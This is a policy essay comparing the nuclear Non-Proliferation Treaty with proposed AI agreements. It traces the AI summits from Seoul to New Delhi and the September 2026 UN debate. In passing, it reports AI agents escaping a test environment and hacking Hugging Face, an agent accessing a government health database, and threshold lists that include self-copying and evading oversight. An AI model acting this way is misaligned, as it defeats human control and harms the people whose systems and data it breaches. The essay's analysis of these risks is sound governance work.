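The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so by then.

| Article | States without nuclear weapons | Nuclear-weapon states |
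|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not make or acquire nuclear weapons | Must not give them to others; no limit on their own |
| III | Must accept inspection of all civilian nuclear material | No duty to accept inspection |
| IV | Right to civilian technology | Same right |
| VI | Must negotiate on disarmament | Same duty |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Its staff measure a country's nuclear material and compare the results with the country's records to check whether any material is missing.

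Under Article IV, members have an "inalienable" right to civilian technology, and those that can help others should do so, with particular attention to developing areas, but the article specifies no sum of money. Article VI requires negotiations "in good faith" but sets no deadline or number of warheads. In a non-binding 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice said governments must also bring these talks to a conclusion.

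Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is an early example of benefit sharing. Engineers in the 1960s hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, so the nuclear powers agreed to supply the devices cheaply, without charging for research and development. The idea proved impractical, and countries without nuclear weapons got nothing from it. An AI agreement could repeat this mistake by promising a share of benefits that never appear.

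The NPT places the fewest restrictions on the countries that built the bomb first, which is nearly the reverse of the climate convention, which assigns more responsibility to the countries that caused most of the problem.

### How governments struck the bargain

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty, but they negotiated it in a Geneva committee of 18 nations that included eight non-aligned states, among them India, Mexico, Brazil and Nigeria. These states did not want to give up a weapon for nothing. In 1965 the UN General Assembly backed them by calling for an acceptable balance of obligations between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them.

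In August 1967, the two superpowers presented drafts that mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. The records of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament include a response from India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi. Mexico proposed a binding article that listed a test ban, an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons and the elimination of stockpiles. The superpowers accepted a duty to negotiate, which became Article VI, but left the specific aims in the preamble. Mexico also helped strengthen the promise of civilian technology.

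*NPT@50*, from the New Delhi defence institute IDSA, explains that from 1962 India had sought a single, much broader agreement that would end nuclear tests and the production of bomb material, and reduce existing stockpiles to zero. China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, tested its first bomb two years later. The treaty would therefore let China keep its weapons while forbidding India to build any.

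In April 1968 the Indian ambassador M. A. Husain summarised his government's public case against the draft. Husain (1968), in *NPT and Security Assurances*, listed four reasons for calling it discriminatory:

- It did not stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons.
- It had no meaningful link to disarmament.
- It would hamper civilian nuclear work in other countries.
- It imposed inspections only on countries without nuclear weapons.

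The text supports the first and last complaints. The second is partly right, since Article VI exists but is vague. The third is more debatable, because Article III requires inspections to avoid hampering economic development.

India also had reasons other than fairness. Nine days later, the prime minister's secretary, Haksar (1968), in *instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, advised Indira Gandhi to judge the treaty by India's own interests. He recalled that India had also refused to sign the peace treaty with Japan because it was "unequal and discriminatory". A complaint about discrimination can be sincere and also protect an option that a government wants to keep.

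India never joined the NPT. Madhyamam's *India votes against United Nations draft resolutions on NPT* reports its later position that there was "no question" of joining as a state without nuclear weapons. India can't join as a nuclear-weapon state either, because its first nuclear test came in 1974, seven years after the treaty's cut-off. Changing the cut-off would need the consent of all five recognised nuclear powers.

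### What the bargain achieved

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 190 members. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. Article X allows a member to withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, so a country can acquire civilian technology as a member and then leave.

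Seventeen countries sought nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009, according to data in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017). Seven succeeded, including South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ten that did not succeed were Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Syria and Taiwan, although Miller allows that the Iranian and Syrian programmes may have continued. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the warheads they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

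The NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits the treaty and the system around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. There are nine today, though the treaty wasn't the only reason. American pressure helped stop South Korea and Taiwan from building nuclear weapons, and inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme after the country lost a war.

The civilian rewards were too small to explain why so many countries stayed in the treaty. The IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund, which supports work such as cancer treatment and crop breeding, has recently had a target of roughly €90 million a year, all from voluntary contributions. That is less than two cents per person in the developing countries outside China. Countries also get reactors and fuel from one another, but they usually pay for them.

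A better explanation is that members wanted their neighbours to stay non-nuclear. Suppose two rivals, neither of which has the bomb, each face these invented payoffs:

| | Neighbour abstains | Neighbour builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country abstains | 0 | −10 |
| Country builds | 3 | −4 |

Each country does better by building the bomb, whatever its neighbour does, so both build and each gets a payoff of −4. If inspectors can detect cheating early enough for the neighbour to respond, cheating also leads to −4, and both countries prefer to abstain. The treaty is then worth 4 to each country, even if they receive no reactors and the nuclear powers never disarm.

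### Does civilian help spread the bomb?

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann thinks that giving countries civilian nuclear help as a reward for restraint undermines that restraint. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed by pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building weapons, especially if they faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk.

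India is the best-known example. In 1955 Canada agreed to build it a 40-megawatt research reactor, and India promised to use the reactor and its materials only for peaceful purposes. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) reports that Canada and the United States each supplied half of the first uranium fuel. India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 test, which it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Fuhrmann writes in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that the United States gave Iran a research reactor when the two were allies. Between 1988 and 1992, Iran secretly used fuel pellets irradiated in that reactor to experiment with separating plutonium.

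Miller looked only at nuclear power programmes and found little sign of danger. His data give the yearly chance that a country started seeking the bomb between 1954 and 2000:

| Definition of a power programme | Countries without one | Countries with one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |

Multiplying these rates by the number of observations shows that they rest on only 15 weapons programmes. One began in a country with a working power reactor, and three in countries still building their first. Those three cases are enough to reverse the comparison. After Miller allowed for income and industrial capacity, the broader definition was associated with 40 percent higher odds of seeking nuclear weapons, but this was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied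 the odds by about seven. Miller concedes that an effect is hard to detect with so few cases.

Miller argues that power programmes also create obstacles to a bomb. They give foreign intelligence agencies reactors and purchases to watch, and they make a country vulnerable to sanctions. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Iraq avoided much of this scrutiny in the 1980s by pursuing enrichment without a power programme. In 1983 the CIA reported that it could identify no Iraqi weapons programme, and it thought any such programme would depend on a foreign reactor.

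The two findings conflict less than they seem, because Fuhrmann counts training and research reactors, which Miller leaves out. The Canadian reactor in India supports Fuhrmann's finding but does not count as a power programme in Miller's data. Miller also cites research by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow that links the IAEA's technical aid on nuclear fuel to a higher risk of proliferation. However, a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help, which may explain some of the correlation.

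Nuclear help therefore looks safer when it leaves a country dependent on imported fuel than when it teaches the country to make bomb material. Fuhrmann recommends that suppliers require their customers not to build uranium enrichment or plutonium separation plants. In 2004, President George W. Bush similarly asked the main supplier countries to stop selling this technology to states that did not already have it. His proposal failed to win agreement, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). It would have added a second permanent division between countries with a technology and those without it.

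### The few who kept their weapons

Members originally agreed to the treaty for 25 years. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so the countries without nuclear weapons lost their chance to make the next extension depend on disarmament. The nuclear powers instead made further promises, which *Is the NPT too big to fail* (Gaillot, 2026) lists as 13 practical steps towards disarmament in 2000 and a 64-point action plan in 2010.

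The nuclear powers have reduced the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. But most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War, and all of them still have nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. *A Broken Bargain*, published by the British think tank BASIC, notes that every nuclear-armed state is modernising its forces and that several are adding warheads.

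India's later treatment gave other members a different grievance. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal* describes how President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh worked from 2005 to 2008 to open civilian nuclear trade with India. Huntley reports in *Nuclear Fallout* that the main supplier countries then exempted India from their rules. India agreed to put more of its civilian reactors under inspection but kept its weapons. Countries that had renounced the bomb to get the same trade could reasonably question what they had gained by doing so.

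In May 2026 a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without an agreed document, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted that the document state that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft to the members.

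Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the conference's failure to its focus on a single regional dispute and argues that these conferences should avoid such a focus. But the draft was already weak. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the five recognised nuclear powers had removed calls for them to begin disarmament negotiations, and even milder requests for openness about their arsenals. A deal on Iran would have produced an agreed document, but it would not have repaired the bargain. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, found in November that members remained divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and civilian use.

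No member left the treaty in protest. A treaty can lose much of its legitimacy and still be better for its members than having no treaty, which in this case could mean a neighbour with nuclear weapons.

### How far the parallel with AI holds

The research on civilian help suggests the form of access to AI would matter. A country that uses a frontier model through a foreign company's servers is like one that imports reactor fuel, because the supplier can watch for misuse and cut off the service. A country that receives the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is closer to one with its own enrichment plant, because it could remove the safeguards and the supplier could not take the weights back. But access through foreign servers offers little of the independence many governments want from AI, so they may find the safer offer less attractive.

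A deal that let today's leaders keep their frontier systems but barred others from building them would invite all four of India's objections. Anyone proposing an AI version of the NPT would have to answer those objections, probably by subjecting the leaders to limits and inspections too.

An AI deal would also lack the NPT's strongest attraction, the assurance that other non-nuclear states won't acquire nuclear weapons. Kenya gains little if Ghana promises not to train a frontier model, since neither is close to doing so. The danger to both comes mainly from companies in the United States and China. For most developing countries, the main benefit of an AI treaty would have to be restraint by the leading AI powers, but the nuclear powers have kept their promise of restraint less well than their other promises under the NPT.

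Private ownership further weakens the parallel. The nuclear powers controlled their own weapons programmes, but companies build frontier AI, so a government that signed a treaty would need laws and inspectors to make those companies comply. AI models are also much easier to copy than bombs. The IAEA assumes that each simple bomb needs about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. A thief who steals a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, though running many copies still takes a lot of computing power.

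The speed at which AI changes may be the hardest difference from nuclear technology to accommodate. Governments could use a fixed date in 1967 to decide who counted as a nuclear-weapon state because a nuclear test is easy to recognise and the material for a bomb is still hard to make. An AI capability that only two countries have today may be widely available within a few years, as the fall in the price of ChatGPT-level models suggests. NPT members will not hold their next review conference until 2031, but an AI agreement would need a technical body that could change the agreement's capability thresholds within months. Governments would have to accept those changes without negotiating a new treaty each time.

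## The AI summits from Seoul to New Delhi

At the second AI summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, governments promised to set common thresholds for frontier AI. At the first, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, they had warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, later contrasted those words with India's choice of "impact" as the theme of the 2026 summit. By then the threshold pledge no longer appeared in the summit texts, which dealt mainly with access to AI.

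### The promise at Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit, 27 countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They gave two examples of dangerous capabilities: an AI system helping non-state groups to obtain chemical or biological weapons, and an AI system evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

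The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. That overstated the agreement, since ministers had agreed only to a plan and an ambition, with no penalty for missing the date.

The pledge also covered only part of what an agreement on acceptable risk would need. Suppose a model without safeguards would create a 1 in 100 yearly chance of catastrophe, and safeguards cut this to 1 in 5,000. Two governments could agree that the first figure is severe and still disagree about whether the second is low enough to release the model. Sixteen AI companies went further at the same summit, promising to define the level of risk they considered intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level.

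Nine of the 27 countries that signed were low- or middle-income: India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. Rwanda was the only low-income one. Chile, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which also signed, have high incomes but belong to the G77, the developing countries' group at the United Nations. China took part in the talks but did not sign.

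The developing countries gave up almost nothing, because none of them had a company at the frontier. They didn't get much either. Ministers agreed that the benefits of AI "should be shared equitably" and wanted more joint research and training with developing countries, but named no donor or sum of money.

### The work that followed

The OECD and two British research centres surveyed experts on thresholds in the autumn of 2024. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, report answers from 166 of the 379 people they invited. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Some of the average scores were:

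| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Countries should harmonise their thresholds | 1.14 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should automatically rule out deployment | 0.00 |
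| A single threshold should define unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted an upper limit on risk, but they didn't trust the available estimates enough to make the limit binding. They also had no favourite method for setting it. Expert opinion (0.63), limits from other dangerous industries (0.61) and cost–benefit analysis (0.59), which Jones's model uses, all got only moderate support. About 61 percent of those who gave their location lived in the United States, Britain or France, so the survey is weak evidence of what experts in poorer countries would accept.

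Before the Paris summit, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, urged governments to set interim limits on AI without waiting for numerical risk estimates. Its *AI risk thresholds* proposed limits based on whether a model could copy itself, improve its own code or help someone synthesise biological agents, together with a ceiling on training computation. It argued that regulators in radiology and food safety have also relied on expert consensus to set interim limits where they lacked data. Governments did not adopt the proposal at Paris.

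They held an expert discussion instead. Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD invited people from the nuclear and aviation industries to meet AI developers and the EU's AI Office. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the American aviation regulator allows a one in a billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Several participants doubted that anyone could set such a figure for AI, because frontier systems are new, keep changing and have countless uses. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

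Participants also had trouble translating a risk threshold into a capability threshold. An invented example shows why. Suppose governments agree that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack with an engineered disease must stay below 1 in 10,000, and that each attempt without AI has a 1 in 10 million chance of success. The amount of help that a model may give then depends on how many people try:

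| Attempts per year | Risk without AI | How far AI could raise the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in a million | 100 times |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Not at all |

Nobody knows which row is right, so two governments with the same risk threshold could reasonably choose capability thresholds a hundred times apart.

No government appears to have published a maximum acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe. Existing official thresholds measure training computation. The European Union uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, and an American executive order, since rescinded, imposed reporting duties above 10²⁶. These thresholds help officials decide which models to examine, but do not set an acceptable level of risk.

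### Paris, Kigali and the BRICS statement

The deadline passed at the Paris summit in February 2025. The final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) has 60 signatories: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. They include 21 of the 27 countries that had promised thresholds at Seoul. The signatories praised the two earlier summits and took note of "the voluntary commitments launched there", but proposed no thresholds. Their priorities were jobs, energy use, wider access to AI and a platform for public-interest AI projects.

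China and India signed the Paris summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. DW (2025) reports that the American vice president, JD Vance, warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation. According to eWeek, a representative of the British prime minister said that Britain would only sign initiatives in its national interest. The effort to agree on thresholds had therefore lost the support of the country with most of the leading AI companies, and Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, now disagreed with most of its partners.

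ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a civil society tracker that found six of the sixteen companies had fully met their Seoul commitments by the Paris deadline, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

Two months later, African governments met in Kigali, Rwanda, to set their own agenda. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 52 of the continent's 54 UN members as signatories. They promised regional data centres, cheaper computing for universities and start-ups, AI courses at every level of education, and a $60 billion fund drawing on public, private and philanthropic money. According to allAfrica, the fund is meant to lift 11 million people out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year by 2030. It amounts to a one-off $40 for each of about 1.5 billion Africans, and the declaration does not name any contributors.

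The governments at Kigali cited the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits in their preamble and endorsed an African scientific panel to study AI's risks as well as its benefits. They did not mention thresholds, although Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had signed the Seoul pledge less than a year earlier.

In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, made a stronger demand. They declared that all countries, whatever their level of development, "have the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI". The right to develop AI matters most for any bargain over risk, because it would conflict with a deal that reserved frontier training for a few countries, as the nuclear treaty reserved weapons. Cheap access to a foreign model could satisfy a government that claimed only a right to benefit.

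BRICS leaders called for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental tasks. The danger they described was control by a few actors, which would increase inequality and make other countries dependent. They accepted a duty to address long-term risks, but "in accordance with national policies". Each government would therefore choose its own limit, as it does with emissions under the Paris Agreement.

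### New Delhi

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country. The published text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and the UN's agricultural development fund as endorsers. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) initially reported 86 countries, so a few probably joined late. The United States, Britain and China are on the list, as is every Seoul country except Nigeria and Türkiye.

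The New Delhi Declaration is mostly about development:

- On access, governments took note of a charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI, which promotes basic AI resources and local innovation.
- On computing power, they recognised that AI resources need to be more affordable, and that better research infrastructure would help scientists in more countries.
- On skills, they took note of principles for retraining workers and a handbook on workforce development.

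None of this is binding. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a short text, and no government promised a specific number of chips or amount of money. The section on safety is equally noncommittal. In it, governments recognised the importance of security, voluntary measures by industry and "appropriate policy frameworks", but did not mention frontier AI, catastrophe or thresholds.

AI companies also committed in New Delhi to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the American think tank IAPS, calls this a retreat from Seoul and notes that several companies had still not published the safety frameworks they promised there. At the New Delhi summit, Sam Altman of OpenAI said early forms of superintelligence could be a couple of years away and suggested an international agency for AI like the one that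 inspects nuclear material.

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that his country "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the United States signed the declaration anyway because it was voluntary. If so, wide support for the declaration is poor evidence that its signatories would accept a limit.

### Did development displace safety?

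Many observers think the summits moved away from AI's most serious risks. IAPS describes a continued official shift away from frontier AI, and Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* had already reported that discussion of AI's risks was sidelined in Paris. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticizes the New Delhi summit for avoiding hard risks and creating no means of enforcement. Over the same period, the predicted dates for powerful AI moved closer.

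Others think the early summits had the wrong agenda. The AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group, recalls that Bletchley's focus on future existential risks provoked heated demands for attention to harms AI was already causing. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* describes a panel on safe AI in Africa where Ambassador Philip Thigo of Kenya recast AI safety around African concerns instead of speculative ones. CPPR, an Indian think tank, argues in *India AI Summit* that New Delhi turned AI governance towards inclusion, access, growth and digital sovereignty, which mattered more to India. Brookings adds that much of the world feared being excluded from AI by cost, regulation or systems that did not fit its needs.

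The second view explains why the new agenda was popular, but it does not show that poor countries ended the old one. Nine low- and middle-income countries had been willing to sign the pledge. It lapsed at a summit in Paris, hosted by a rich country, after a change of government in Washington.

Development did not clearly win either. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* argues that solidarity and social impact were never central to any of the summits, including New Delhi. Investment did better. IAPS reports that India announced infrastructure pledges of more than $250 billion, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". A poor country without a large market could leave the summit without protection from frontier AI or a firm promise of access to it.

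### Safety as a way to adopt AI

Wiaterek and colleagues argue that investing in safety would help poorer countries adopt AI. Besides M-PESA and Costa Rica, they cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never produced power. They blame such failures on neglect of local conditions, such as limited engineering capacity and environmental hazards. In contrast, they write, the International Atomic Energy Agency includes safety in its training and infrastructure programmes. They also expect stable rules to attract foreign investors.

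They put the cost of cybercrime in Africa in 2021 at 10 percent of GDP, or $4.12 billion, but Africa's yearly output is well over $2 trillion, so the dollar figure is less than 0.2 percent of it. The case for secure systems holds without the 10 percent figure, since the Costa Rican attack alone did serious damage.

Expertise would also help poorer countries negotiate thresholds. A government without experts who can test a frontier model has to trust the developer or a foreign laboratory to report whether the model has crossed a threshold. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* proposes that the Africa AI Council, which governments endorsed at Kigali, start with a temporary working group and then create a permanent task force. These bodies would be cheap compared with data centres, and rich countries could pay for them without giving away dangerous technology.

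### Why no common threshold emerged

The lack of reliable risk estimates would have made the Seoul pledge difficult for any government. But it doesn't explain why ministers failed to produce even a rough list of forbidden capabilities, since Western and Chinese scientists had published one in March 2024, two months before the summit. That list, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce, included self-copying without approval, help with weapons of mass destruction, and autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses.

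Meanwhile, companies wrote their own thresholds. They have the models, the test results and most of the specialists, and by the Paris summit their frameworks covered similar dangers: weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. This gave governments a reason to wait. It also left each company to judge when its own product was too dangerous to sell, the arrangement that experts in the survey liked least. Private-sector respondents were less supportive than others of basing capability thresholds on an agreed level of risk (−0.08 against 0.70).

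No state offered anything in exchange for a threshold, either. The ozone treaty tied limits to money, but governments at the AI summits discussed both limits and access without making one depend on the other. In New Delhi, the United States offered its partners export finance, technical volunteers and American chips and models. Nothing in Brookings' account ties that offer to support for limits on frontier AI, so a country had no reason to agree to limits in order to get it.

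The small island states campaigned for years for the 1.5°C limit, but no comparable group of countries seems to have campaigned for the Seoul thresholds, perhaps because no country can yet identify a specific loss it will suffer from AI, as the island states can with land lost to rising seas. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, but governments set no new date for the thresholds in either the Paris or the New Delhi text.

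## The United Nations debate of September 2026 and the Paris call

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI capabilities to advance more slowly so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him.

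Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI to the arms industry in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), arguing that the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. At the UN General Assembly's annual debate that month, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, up from five speakers four years earlier. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the dangers of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. Rich and poor governments took positions on the same danger within a few days of each other.

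### The Call for Control

Norway and Finland published their appeal on 21 September. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have the expertise to evaluate AI.
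- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The leaders wanted all this "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", but they offered no money, computing power or technology to prevent that. The closest they came was the help with evaluation, which would let a poorer government check a developer's safety claims for itself.

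The proposed institution revives part of the Seoul pledge on common thresholds, but without a deadline or a list of capabilities. Crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting, where governments might agree on a pause or might not agree on anything. This makes the idea easy to support, since a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated can expect few such meetings. But the companies most likely to cross a threshold are in the United States and China, and neither government signed. If those companies reported a new capability only when they released the model, other states would meet too late to influence its training.

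Mandatory testing before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were still being tested when they escaped.

The list of 21 September has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, perhaps because another had joined the list, which remained open.

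The middle-income countries that signed at the launch were Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye. India, Brazil, Nigeria, China and the United States did not sign. Britain, France and Japan had not signed as of 22 September either. The 20 signatories have about 500 million people, or 6 percent of the world's population.

### What developing countries said

Nigeria had signed the Seoul pledge in 2024, but its government now sounded impatient with talk of danger. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Vice President Kashim Shettima told the General Assembly, according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but said it could also transform health care, education and farming. The remark could mean that Nigeria would accept a substantial risk for development,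 or that its leaders think the risk is small. A side payment might persuade the government in the first case, but in the second it would need evidence of the danger.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to regulation on principle. He promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively and offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said each nation has a right to develop "its own models and deployment strategies". This resembles India's position on nuclear weapons in 1968, when it refused to give up an option that others were keeping. Rich countries also want their own models. President Emmanuel Macron of France said every region should have its own computing power and language models, and that France would take part in the race to build frontier systems.

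Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that humans must limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, which goes further than anything in the Call. He also warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If a few countries set the pace and restricted everyone else, he argued, a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of exclusion (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). Two months later, Pakistan asked the Council for guardrails on military AI and human control of decisions about nuclear weapons (Geo News, *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race*, 2026).

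Whether a limit amounts to gatekeeping depends on how it treats existing systems. Suppose governments adopt a capability threshold in 2027 that an American model crossed in 2026 and a Pakistani one would reach in 2030. If the rules cover only new models, the American company can keep selling its model while the Pakistani company waits for approval. If they cover every model above the threshold, both companies must pass the same tests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured the first countries to build nuclear weapons, and neither Pakistan nor India ever joined it.

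Several other governments mainly wanted a part in writing the rules. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that all states should have the chance to shape the rules for a technology that will affect them. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African stake in the rules and linked the request to the continent's minerals. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", Dunya News reports. Her prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed a proposed fund for training and expertise and pointed out that AI infrastructure depends on minerals such as cobalt.

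Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, was more concerned with practical access. He asked for technology transfer, training and affordable prices, so that the digital divide would not become an AI divide.

Brazil did not sign the Call at its launch, although President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva supported regulation. He accused a handful of technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). He said that failing to regulate them would be unforgivable. Not signing the Call is therefore poor evidence that a government opposes limits on AI.

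### The United States and China

President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme for controlling AI and that his government would promote the technology instead of restraining it, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reports. At the Security Council, his science adviser Michael Kratsios warned against letting dialogue "drift toward global governance" and argued that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, according to Shang and Tan (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Xinhua report.

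China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked governments to give development and safety equal weight. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises China's position as a call for shared global governance. That position is closer than the American one to what many developing countries want, but it doesn't commit China to a limit. Shang and Tan's account of the speech includes no promise to restrain Chinese companies. Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls and wanted international talks to proceed by consensus, which would let any one government block a common limit.

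The company leaders who addressed the Council were more willing to accept rules than the American government was. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that both Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards and a system for reporting incidents. Amodei also suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This ban would hardly hold back development in poor countries, so rich and poor governments have little to bargain over. Limits on training a model that could help make such weapons would be harder to agree on, because the same model might help design medicines.

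The United States and China also reached a narrow deal on AI incidents that month. If it prevents an accident, every country benefits, including those outside the deal. But the two governments could keep information about incidents to themselves, even though some of the victims live in other countries. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. A poorer country might not detect such a breach, so it has more reason to want the shared incident reports proposed in the Call.

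### BRICS and open models

Earlier in September, BRICS leaders had met in New Delhi and issued a joint declaration in which they asked for access, safety, security and cooperation on AI, especially for the Global South. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, published in the Indian newspaper *The Pioneer*, MK (2026) complains that the declaration offered no restraint on frontier development, although the companies themselves were asking for a slowdown. The criticism is fair, but the omission reveals little about individual members' views, since a joint declaration usually contains only what all members accept. South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, both BRICS members, signed the Call a week later.

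President Xi Jinping used the New Delhi meeting to propose cooperation on open-source AI and large language models. Pakistan, which isn't a BRICS member, has signed up as a founder of another Chinese project, the planned World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. These offers make it easier for a country to refuse a limit. If Pakistan can download a good Chinese model for free, an American threat to withhold access puts much less pressure on it. The offers also give China influence over any agreement, because a limit that depended on withholding access would fail unless Chinese suppliers took part.

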